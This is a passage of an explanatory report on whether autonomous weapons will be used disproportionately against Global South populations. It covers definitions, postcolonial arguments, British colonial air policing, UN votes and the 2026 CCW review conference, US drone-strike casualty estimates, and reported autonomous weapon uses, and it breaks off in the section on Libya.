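# Will autonomous weapons be used disproportionately against populations in the Global South?

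## What does the claim mean, and why do people believe it?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Some governments, campaigners and scholars expect the weapons to be used mainly against people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. States that develop the weapons answer that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

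### The machines

Catherine Connolly explains how an autonomous weapon works in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty to guarantee "meaningful human control", which has no agreed legal definition but roughly means that a person understands and can decide on each use of force. The weapon carries a target profile, a stored description of what counts as a target based on things sensors can measure, such as heat, weight, shape and movement. Once a person switches the weapon on, it compares sensor data with the profile and attacks if the two match. Nobody approves the individual strike, and the person who launched the weapon may not know whom or what it will hit, or exactly where and when. Connolly quotes the Red Cross as saying that it is "the vehicle or the victim that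 triggers the strike". Her example is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 had been used in Libya in a mode that let it attack without a data link to an operator.

The Kargu-2 is also a loitering munition, a flying explosive that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives onto the target. Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapons, but many need a person to pick the target. Russia has reportedly used another loitering munition, the KUB-BLA, in Ukraine.

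Remotely piloted drones are different from autonomous weapons. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the American MQ-9 Reaper from an air base outside Las Vegas, according to the Sydney Review of Books. With the armed drones used over Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, a person made the final decision to fire, according to Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017).

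Target-recommendation software proposes people or places to attack and leaves the decision to a human. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to suggest people to strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* cites reports that officers approved such suggestions quickly and with minimal checking, and argues that strikes of this kind "do not sit far from" autonomous ones. An army could also connect the software to a weapon that attacks the listed targets by itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* records that the campaign has since widened its work to cover these programs, and notes that states still have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

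Much of the harm that critics cite came from piloted drones and recommendation software, where a person still made the decision to attack, however hastily. That harm is therefore evidence about autonomous weapons only by analogy.

### What "Global South" covers

"Global South" is a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East. It takes in China and India, which have large arms industries, and usually Türkiye, which builds the Kargu-2, as well as Libya, where someone used it. Ishmael Bhila, who studies the part that small states play in making law on these weapons, told RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law, that the label is "almost useless" for analysing the negotiations. Bhila's complaint is that it puts Russia, China and India in one group with small states that want strict rules. (Most definitions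 leave Russia out, though the point survives without it.)

A second ambiguity is whether the claim is about place or race. Chengeta (2022), in the Chatham House chapter *Autonomous weapon systems*, predicts that the likely victims are "people of color and civilians in the Muslim world". If an American police force killed a Black person with an armed robot, the death would fit that prediction but would not count as an attack in the Global South.

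### Four claims in one

People who say that the weapons will fall disproportionately on the South may mean any of these things:

- Richer states will use autonomous weapons against poorer populations.
- Militaries will test the weapons on those populations first.
- The machines will misidentify some groups of people more often than others.
- The weapons will spread to armies and armed groups inside the South.

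Chengeta's chapter is mainly about how powerful states use the weapons. The prediction about testing appears in an essay by the diplomat E. Garcia for Beyond the Horizon, a security think tank. Garcia expects militaries to deploy the weapons first in developing countries, "as a proving ground". *AI warfare and power*, a blog from SOAS, the London university that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, describes this as already happening. Companies in rich nations own the technology, it says, and the technology is "deployed, tested, and normalised in the Global South". An earlier, civilian version of the idea appears in *Decolonial AI* (2020), which lists beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real people, among the places where colonial relations persist in computing.

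The claim about misidentification concerns algorithmic bias, which means that a program's errors differ systematically between groups of people. Hayley Ramsay-Jones makes this claim in Stop Killer Robots' *Intersectionality and Racism* (2021), relying mostly on the record of facial recognition and police software. The Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* treats the arrival of these weapons on the continent as certain, because African states depend on foreign arms suppliers and those suppliers are building autonomous systems.

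Any of these predictions can come true without the others. A weapon that identified everyone equally well could still be used only against poor countries if only rich countries owned it. And a government in the South could buy such a weapon and use it against its own citizens, adding to the casualties there without any rich country ordering the attack.

### Disproportionate to what?

In international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, "disproportionate" describes a single attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In the claim about the Global South, the word describes a pattern across many attacks, all of which could be lawful.

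Whether autonomous weapons are used disproportionately against people in the Global South depends on the baseline. Most armed conflicts may already take place there. If so, any widely used weapon will be used mostly in that region, whether or not its owners single it out.

As a made-up example, suppose armies and armed groups carry out 1,000 attacks with autonomous weapons in a year, and 800 of them, or 80%, happen in the Global South. We can divide that 80% by the South's share of whatever baseline we choose. If the result is above 1, the South has more attacks than the baseline would predict.

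| Baseline | South's share (invented) | Ratio | Disproportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 85% | 0.94 | No |
| Armed conflicts | 90% | 0.89 | No |
| Conflict deaths | 60% | 1.33 | Yes |
| Attacks with other weapons | 70% | 1.14 | Yes |

The same 800 attacks give two answers. (The low share of deaths would arise if one very bloody war were under way in the North.)

Population is a crude baseline because it treats people in peaceful countries as if they were as exposed as people in war zones. Counting conflicts gives a small insurgency the same weight as a war between large armies. Counting deaths corrects for scale, but the total includes deaths caused by the autonomous attacks themselves. Counting attacks with other weapons comes closest to isolating the effect of autonomy, because those attacks already reflect where the wars are and who fights them. But if bombs and piloted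 drones are already used unfairly against the South, a ratio of 1 would mean that autonomous weapons are just as unfair.

None of the four baselines accounts for wars that happen only because autonomous weapons exist. If the weapons lead governments to intervene more often in the South, the region's shares of conflicts and attacks both rise, so the ratio between them hardly changes even though more people die. Detecting this would require a comparison with a world without the weapons. The total also doesn't show who attacked. If local armies and armed groups launched 700 of the 800 strikes, we could infer very little about richer states from the total.

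### The postcolonial argument

Postcolonial writers study how the relations of empire persist after it ends. Their argument about autonomous weapons, combined here from several authors, has four steps. First, few states own the technology. Second, those states risk no soldiers when they use it, so using force is politically easier for them. Third, the people under attack can neither hit back nor obtain redress. Fourth, colonial air policing and this century's drone campaigns have already shown that such an imbalance leads to attacks on people in the Global South.

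The step about ownership is a factual claim, and the facts are changing. Garcia expects the gap in military technology to widen, with few developing countries able to catch up, and warns of "digital neocolonialism" if the gap comes to resemble the lead European powers once had over their colonies. Among African states, Bhila could name only South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt as heading towards developing or using such weapons. Yet Bhila also counted more than thirty private companies working on them by 2019, and considers it certain that armed groups will get them, since they need only add AI to an existing drone. Ownership may stay concentrated for the most capable systems but not for cheap ones. The more widely ownership spreads, the more the danger to people in the South comes from their neighbours and their own governments, which is a different argument from the one about empire.

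#### Cheaper force

A government that sends soldiers abroad has to account at home for the ones who die. Garcia argues that if it sends machines instead, its leaders will authorise force more readily and put less effort into negotiation. States hold back from using nuclear weapons because they are so destructive, but autonomous weapons, in Garcia's view, would seem usable on almost any occasion. Garcia adds that when commanders expect no losses on their own side, the only deaths left for them to weigh are the civilian deaths they have already decided to accept. Garcia is therefore suspicious of the claim that precise machines save lives, which the essay calls the "argument of benevolence". To people in the South, that argument can look like a justification for intervening.

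The obvious objection is that any long-range weapon lowers the attacker's risk, whether or not it is autonomous. Artillery and cruise missiles did so long before drones had target recognition. Priya Satia, a historian critical of drones, acknowledges in *Drones* (2014) that technologies of distance "have long been central to the history of warfare" and that people have always feared that they make violence casual. A Reaper crew in Nevada is already out of reach of anyone on the ground in Yemen, so replacing the crew with software cannot make the attacker any safer.

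Critics reply that, apart from any effect on danger, autonomy distances people psychologically from killing. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, observes that with a piloted drone the human is physically absent from the place where the weapon fires. With an autonomous weapon the human is "psychologically" absent too, because nobody decides on the spot to open fire. Garcia adds that "the moral pain of killing" helps restrain war and makes it politically harder to wage.

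This only partly answers the objection. It gives a reason why killing might trouble the killers less, but it does not show that governments with piloted drones would go to war more often once they had autonomous ones. In Garcia's argument, the political deterrent to war is mainly the deaths of soldiers, which piloted drones already avoid. The critics' stronger argument may be about the number of weapons. Each Reaper in the air needs a crew, and weapons without crews do not have that limit, so the same military could keep far more of them over far more places. One could study past interventions to see whether leaders use force more freely when it has fewer consequences for them, but Garcia reasons from incentives instead.

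#### No reply and no redress

Garcia describes the likely targets as countries "lacking the means to deter coercion and aggression". Chengeta is more concerned with who should answer for an unlawful killing by a machine. This is unclear, and Ramsay-Jones lists the programmer, the manufacturer, the commanding officer and "the machine itself" as possibilities. Chengeta imagines that an autonomous weapon had killed George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. The public could see the officer do it, but if a machine had killed Floyd, there would have been no one to see and officials could have blamed a malfunction.

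Chengeta finds the same loophole in American diplomatic papers, in which the United States promises to reduce "unintended engagements". The law, Chengeta objects, requires armies to refrain from indiscriminate attacks, not just to make fewer of them. Chengeta also asks, "unintended engagement with whom?", arguing that people take accidents lightly when they happen to others.

Autonomy may add only a little to this injustice if victims already go without redress when a human pulls the trigger. Chengeta's own evidence includes a long record of Western soldiers and police who killed people of colour and faced no serious consequences. Chengeta would answer that a visible culprit at least makes protest possible, as it did after Floyd's death. That seems right, but the argument depends on publicity, and bystanders filmed few of the strikes in remote parts of Yemen or Pakistan.

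#### Colonial air policing

Britain occupied what is now Iraq during the First World War and kept it afterwards under a League of Nations mandate. Iraqis rebelled in 1920. The British government was short of money and also faced revolts in Ireland, Egypt and India, so in 1921 it turned to the Royal Air Force (RAF), whose aircraft patrolled the country and bombed villages and tribes on information from agents on the ground. Britain introduced modified versions on the North West Frontier of India in 1924 and in Aden, in present-day Yemen, in 1928. Policing the empire was the RAF's most important function between the wars, according to MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of David Omissi's book.

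Satia writes that policing involved bombing tribes and villages for harbouring rebels or refusing to pay taxes, and that a hundred casualties in one operation were not unusual. In 1924 Arthur Harris, then a squadron commander, reported that within 45 minutes four or five aircraft could leave a full-sized village "practically wiped out and a third of its inhabitants killed or injured".

Several features of the scheme match what critics now fear. It was cheap, and officials meant it "to elude the democratic check of taxpayers" at a time when the British public wanted its troops home. It was also inaccurate. Pilots got lost, failed to spot whole tribes on the move and sometimes bombed the wrong town. These errors did the RAF little harm, because officials held that Iraqis exaggerated everything and that counting casualties was "a matter of guesswork". *The End of World War I Brought the Beginning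 of Drone Warfare* (Satia, 2018) connects the scheme to the American drones that flew from 2008 over Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, all places that British airpower had reached earlier.

Satia argues that cost alone does not explain this, because aerial control would have saved money in other colonies too, yet Iraq was the only place where Britain at first made it the permanent, everyday method of rule. Satia attributes the choice of Iraq to the beliefs of British agents, who saw it as a flat, featureless desert whose people nobody could trust. Iraq has mountains, marshes and cities. If Satia is right, prejudice about a region helped determine where Britain used a new weapon and how many mistakes it would tolerate there, which is close to what critics of autonomous weapons predict. Fereidooni, a researcher at Cambridge, uses a related idea to analyse language models in present-day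 military software: Edward Said's concept of Orientalism, the Western habit of imagining the East as exotic and inferior.

This history is a limited precedent because it concerns aircraft with people in them. It bears on who gets bombed and hardly at all on what autonomy changes. The colonies also did not remain the main target. Harris went on to lead Bomber Command in the Second World War, and most British airmen in that war had trained or served in the Middle East before they flew against Germany. That supports the prediction that militaries test new weapons on colonised people first, but counts against the prediction that the weapons then stay there. People who cannot shoot back at aircraft may also still be able to resist the government that sends them. Iraqis learned to hide in watercourses and behind hillocks, and anger at the bombing fed repeated insurgencies until a revolution overthrew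 the British-backed monarchy in 1958.

### Digital dehumanisation

Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines its title as a process in which "humans are reduced to data", which someone then uses to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Connolly's explainer places these harms on a scale. An algorithm may give a student an unfair grade, refuse a loan, wrongly flag a family for welfare fraud or lead the police to arrest the wrong person. Autonomous weapons are at the far end of the scale, where the result is a death whether or not the algorithm makes an error. She accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, but argues that digital dehumanisation takes away people's dignity and removes the human who might have hesitated.

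This moral objection applies to every target alike, since a sensor reduces a Norwegian conscript to a heat signature just as it does a Somali herder. To conclude that autonomous weapons will be used disproportionately against the Global South, the campaign needs further premises about who the targets will be and whose data the software handles badly. It supplies them with a decolonial critique, which traces present harms to colonial rule. Stop Killer Robots declares on its page about racism, "Weapons are tools of colonial and imperial power". It argues that former colonial powers in North America and Western Europe have been the largest producers of weapons and have tested and used them widely in colonised countries and small island states. It says Black, Indigenous and other marginalised communities have suffered most from landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons. Ramsay-Jones sees the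 new weapons as an example of "how colonial violence and discrimination continue to manifest".

The critique mixes matters of record with interpretation. Anyone can check, weapon by weapon, where states tested nuclear weapons and who steps on landmines. The view that weapons as such are instruments of empire is a contestable interpretation, since colonised peoples also used weapons to win their independence. The historical record can make the campaign's forecast more plausible, but it cannot establish what share of future attacks will occur in the South.

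Some of the sharpest criticism of this account comes from postcolonial scholars. In *Decentring the governance of AI in the military*, Bhila (2026) argues that writing on military AI tends to treat postcolonial people as victims or overlook them, and describes how they have shaped the debate and helped make its norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has also moved some way towards recognising this role. At the first UN General Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York in May 2025, it praised "the leadership shown by countries of the Global South" in explaining how the weapons would affect them (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

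## Which governments make this argument, and do votes split North against South?

Most governments in the Global South want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but few have argued publicly that richer states will use the weapons mainly against people in the South. Palestine has given the clearest such warning. Caribbean and West African governments have worried more about criminals and armed groups acquiring them. UN votes don't split North against South. The five states that opposed the most recent resolution, in October 2026, were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. European and Latin American governments led the push for a treaty.

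### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

The CCW's 128 parties each have a veto under the consensus rule, and they have agreed no new weapons law in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

A state can use the veto on procedure as well as on substance. In November 2023 Russia objected to letting observers, such as the Red Cross and campaign groups, speak in formal sessions. After a full day of argument, the parties held their whole three-day meeting informally, according to Varella and Acheson's *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). Three years later Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of another conference, again in a dispute over observers, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

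Many Southern governments do not take part in the talks. *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) counts 63 Global South states that have not joined the convention, whereas every Western state except Andorra has. The small states that did join often have too few diplomats to keep up with technical discussions.

Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, thinks moving talks to the UN General Assembly could help the South because every member has a vote there and no single state can block a resolution. Bhila also sees a drawback, which is that a small state can vote for a text it did nothing to shape. In Bhila's view, consensus talks force delegates to work through the substance and tend to produce more effective law.

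### What the regional groups have said

#### Africa

The African Group, the bloc in which African states negotiate at the UN, took up the subject early. South Africa spoke for it in Geneva in April 2018 and Benin in August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an index kept by a disarmament organisation. ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction* quotes at length from a statement by the group that seems to date from that year. The statement called letting machines decide who lives or dies "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". The group asked for a ban on weapons outside human control, a moratorium on developing them until the ban was in place, and a legal definition of human control so that states could not set their own.

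Namibia spoke for the African Group in December 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That year the group asked for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Nigeria spoke for the group in November 2023, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2023). Varella and Acheson list the group among the supporters of a treaty and of meaningful human control.

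In 2018 the group objected to machines killing anyone, and the short published accounts of its 2021 and 2023 positions contain no prediction that richer states will use the weapons against Africans. The group came closest to the postcolonial argument when it worried that nobody would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, which would deprive victims of their right to a remedy.

West African governments went further in their own text, the Freetown Communiqué, which their regional economic bloc, ECOWAS, issued in Sierra Leone on 18 April 2024. (Hoppenbrouwers misdates it to 2023.) In ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), they warned that new technologies, unless developed equitably, "may reinforce existing social, political and economic inequalities" and foster digital dehumanisation. They also feared that autonomous weapons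 would become easy to copy and trade and reach "transnational criminal networks, terrorists, and other non-state armed groups".

The West African governments argued that autonomous weapons would spread within the Global South. They linked this to their region's history of armed conflict and terrorism, which they said weak international regulation of arms had made worse. They did not say in the communiqué that richer states would target West Africans.

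#### Latin America and the Caribbean

Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and issued the Belén Communiqué, committing themselves to work towards new international law. That November, Costa Rica spoke in Geneva for CCW members among the 36 states, some of them European, that had signed the communiqué or a related Ibero-American text. Varella and Acheson report that Costa Rica argued for meaningful human control and for "predictability, proportionality and explainability". This legal and humanitarian case would apply to a target anywhere and includes none of the four claims about the South.

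Caribbean governments adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023 through CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. They said that war had dominated the international debate, whereas they were worried about their domestic security and about weapons reaching "criminal groups, gangs and terrorists". They wanted a treaty to take account of policing and border security too. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes another passage, in which the governments asked states to address risks of discrimination by race, ethnicity and nationality, among other things. The declaration therefore covers the spread of autonomous weapons within the South and, less directly, bias in the weapons themselves.

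The Freetown and Port of Spain texts both use Stop Killer Robots' phrase "digital dehumanisation", and the campaign helped to organise the Caribbean conference. The shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that several governments reached the same view independently. But the governments chose to sign the texts, and the passages on gangs and arms trafficking reflect problems they have at home.

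#### The Non-Aligned Movement

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of 120 mostly Southern states that formed during the Cold War. According to Hoppenbrouwers, Venezuela submitted a paper on the movement's behalf in 2022 that called for a binding instrument and appealed to morality and ethics.

The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) set out a fuller position in a statement that Uganda delivered to the CCW parties. It wanted the experts to consider, among other matters, the risk of an arms race and "the technology gap amongst States". It complained of an imbalance between industrialised and non-aligned countries in making, owning and trading conventional arms. It also accused leading arms producers of "double standards" for trying to restrict small arms while modernising far more destructive weapons.

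This is the closest any of the large groups comes to the first step of the postcolonial argument, that a few states own the technology. But the movement did not say whom those states would attack. It condemned Israel's conduct in Gaza in the same statement but did not connect it to autonomous weapons. It also insisted on every state's right to acquire conventional arms for its own defence. A government that resents the technology gap can try to buy the technology instead of asking for a ban.

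### Palestine and Pakistan

Palestine has made this argument explicitly. At a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, during the war in Gaza, its delegation warned that AI-powered systems were likely "to be tested on populations of the Global South". This implies that the testers come from elsewhere. The warning covers more than the weapons that a treaty would regulate, because "AI-powered systems" also includes software such as Lavender.

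Palestine has also been one of the more active delegations in Geneva. It often speaks as part of a group that in 2021 included Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Bhila finds that most proposals by small Southern states have raised the danger of the weapons spreading and reaching armed groups. Other governments may share Palestine's fear of being a testing ground, but they have rarely made it the centre of a joint proposal.

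Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the Geneva talks began, while American drones were striking its border region. It had an obvious reason to oppose machines that would make such strikes easier, so it might seem the most likely government to make the same argument.

Ten years later, in May 2023, Pakistan's diplomats put more emphasis on security. They told the expert group that humanitarian measures were welcome but "cannot be a substitute to recommendations on addressing the security dimension". Hoppenbrouwers attributes this to Pakistan's rivalry with India. Pakistan fears that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict and would like legal limits on them. If it cannot get those limits, it would rather match India's weapons than go without, and it has set aside money for military AI.

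Pakistan still supports a treaty. In November 2026 its delegation told the CCW parties that they faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". But Pakistan is now most concerned about an attack by another Global South state, so its case for a treaty would be just as strong if no Western military ever used an autonomous weapon in South Asia.

### How states have voted

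The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
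| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly then votes on the committee's text. It passed the resolution by 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023, by 166 to 3 with 15 in 2024, and by 164 to 6 with 7 in 2025. (Totals move between the two votes partly because some delegations miss one of them.)

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in the 2023 committee vote. With the five opponents, thirteen states withheld their support. Ten of them belong to the Global South if we count China, Türkiye, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies. Hoppenbrouwers uses this majority as evidence that the South is divided.

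If about 135 of the 193 UN members belong to the South, then some 7% of Southern governments withheld support for the resolution, against 5% of the others (three out of 58). These rates are nearly the same. More Southern governments withheld support mainly because most UN members are Southern, so their larger number is weak evidence of a North-South split. Neither group opposed the resolution as a bloc.

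It also shows that a joint statement may commit a group's members to very little. Nine of the thirteen belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had called for a binding treaty the year before. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that the movement "has not been very active" in the expert group because its members disagree.

The reasons governments gave in 2023 had little to do with North and South. Russia argued that autonomous weapons can be useful in defence and against terrorism, and that only the CCW should discuss them. Türkiye and Iran objected that there was no agreed definition. The United States also wanted to protect the CCW's role, though it was not among the opponents that year. South Africa had a similar concern about the CCW talks in Geneva, while Brazil thought the experts there would benefit from fresh views. In CADE's summary of the debate, no speaker argues that the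 weapons would be used mainly against the South.

A vote in favour is also a weak commitment. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, which a government could accept without wanting a treaty. The latest total, 163 supporting states, comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

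### What predicts a government's position?

Hoppenbrouwers argues that a country's geopolitical situation is a better guide to its position than whether it belongs to the Global South. States with powerful rivals, or close to likely wars, want to keep the option of owning autonomous weapons. States further from such threats can oppose these weapons at less risk.

India uses AI to run swarms of drones and holds that existing law is enough. Türkiye also opposes new law and has suggested that AI could improve decisions in war. Brazil and Mexico are also sizeable Southern powers, but they are far from where armies are likely to use autonomous weapons, and they have joined smaller states in criticising the weapons. China says it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would not cover those an army is likely to use. This lets it side with smaller Southern states in public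 with little restriction on its own programmes.

The later votes mostly support Hoppenbrouwers's explanation over a simple North-South split. Of the five opponents in 2025 and 2026, only North Korea could count as part of the South. Russia and Israel have been fighting wars, and the United States is a leading developer of military AI. Brazil and Mexico have stayed on the side one would expect given their distance from conflict. In October 2026 they joined France, Germany and Italy in a coalition of 50 states that called for treaty negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

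Some cases fit this explanation less well. India voted against the resolution in committee in 2023 but has not voted against it there since, even though it fought Pakistan in May 2025. The United States joined the opponents in 2025, although its rivals and geography were the same as in 2024. The change of president between the two votes is a more plausible cause. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries and a war on their continent, yet they asked for a strict mandate to negotiate.

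Nearness to conflict is the weaker half of the theory. Few governments are closer to a war than Palestine's, yet it wants strict rules. Pakistan has a stronger rival next door and also wants a treaty. The difference between these two governments and those of India and Türkiye may be whether they expect to gain from an arms race. Hoppenbrouwers partly makes this point when he attributes the milder attitude of states near conflicts to their "interest in acquiring" the weapons. Mali and Niger were both fighting insurgencies when they voted no in 2023, but both also had military governments that were moving closer to Russia. Either fact could explain their votes, so they don't help settle whether nearness to conflict matters.

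He also thought that Southern governments might gradually come to accept the weapons if there was no treaty and their rivals armed themselves. Votes in the First Committee don't show this change, since support was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. But the votes may not reveal it, because a government can back a mild resolution while its army buys drones.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

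The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The Ireland-led coalition of 50 states then proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

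The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Four Northern states (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand) and three Latin American states (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) led the push for negotiations. Russia and the United States resisted, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of motives is partisan, but he gives a specific sequence of drafts. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol" that would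 mainly restate existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding.

Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both were then removed from the text. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

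Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The new talks will run under the same consensus rule.

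## Where have these weapons been used, by whom and against whom?

The best-documented attack by an autonomous weapon killed three civilians in Ukraine in July 2026. Another may have happened in Libya in 2020, but nobody has proved it. Human pilots controlled all the drones in the US campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which critics cite as a precedent. In Sudan's civil war, drones killed more civilians in ten months of 2026 than the US campaigns did in seven years.

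### American drone strikes

Since 2002 the United States has used armed drones to kill suspected militants in countries where it was not openly at war. Pakistan was the main target at first. *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), from the Washington think tank New America, counts 48 US strikes there under George W. Bush, 353 under Barack Obama and 13 in Donald Trump's first year, with none since mid-2018.

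Estimates of civilian deaths differ widely. Serle (2016) compared the official American figures with those of the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) lists New America's count by year.

| Who counted | Period | Countries | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2009–2015 | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia, Libya | 473 | 64–116 |
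| The Bureau | 2009–2015 | The same | Not given | 380–801 |
| New America | 2009–June 2016 | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia | 514 | 216–257 |

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism worked mostly from news reports, supplemented by leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations. *Our methodology* explains that the Bureau gives ranges because its sources disagree. If only one source reported that a strike had killed five civilians, the Bureau recorded 0–5. New America also relies heavily on news reports. Researchers at Columbia Law School called such estimates "an echo chamber of sorts" because the tracking groups draw on the same reports. Agreement between the groups is therefore only weak confirmation that their figures are accurate.

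The official count and the Bureau's differ mainly over who was a civilian. The White House said at least 2,436 people were killed in total, including militants, and the Bureau said at least 2,753. American officials said they had intelligence that outsiders lacked. They also reportedly counted any man of fighting age in a strike zone as a combatant unless evidence later cleared him, though the government denied this when it published its figures.

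In many cases the Americans did not know whom they had killed. In a "signature strike", they attacked people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. Analysts used surveillance to build a "pattern of life", and a crew could fire if the pattern looked like a militant's. Leaked CIA records listed some of the dead only as "other militants" and "foreign fighters", according to Serle. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said of such reports: "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

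The signature used in a signature strike resembles the target profile inside an autonomous weapon, since neither identifies a particular person. But in a signature strike people judged whether the pattern fitted, and they could wait or call off the attack. The campaigns are therefore only indirect evidence of what happens when a machine makes that judgment. They do show where one rich state used a new weapon when it had no crews at risk, and how little it had to explain afterwards.

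Civilian harm also fell while pilots stayed in control. New America's minimum estimate of civilian deaths dropped from 98 in 57 strikes in 2009 to two in 39 strikes in 2015. Changes in orders and intelligence probably explain more of that drop than changes in the aircraft, and the harm from autonomous weapons would also depend on orders.

The bombing in Somalia has since intensified. Trump's second administration had carried out at least 190 air strikes there by May 2026, compared with 48 in Obama's eight years, according to The Nation (2026). The monitoring group Airwars, cited by Common Dreams, estimates that US forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007. Later estimates will be harder to make because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty figures in 2025, according to *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* (2026).

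### Autonomous and loitering weapons in combat

Only two of the four most frequently discussed cases, both in Ukraine, involve an explicit claim that software chose the target of a deadly attack.

| Case | Attacker | Victims | Supplier | Autonomy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Government forces with Turkish support | Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces | Türkiye | Possible, but the mode in use is unknown | UN panel; the maker denies the capability |
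| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Azerbaijan | Mainly Armenian forces | Israel | An operator can choose the target; some models also home in on radar | Strong for use, none public for autonomous attacks on people |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Ukraine | Russian soldiers | Apparently Ukrainian | Reportedly full | One developer's account |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Russia | Three civilians | Russia, with an American-designed computer | Software reportedly chose the final target | Ukrainian analysis of the wreckage |

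#### Libya

In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander supported by the United Arab Emirates and Russia. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" Haftar's retreating fighters and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

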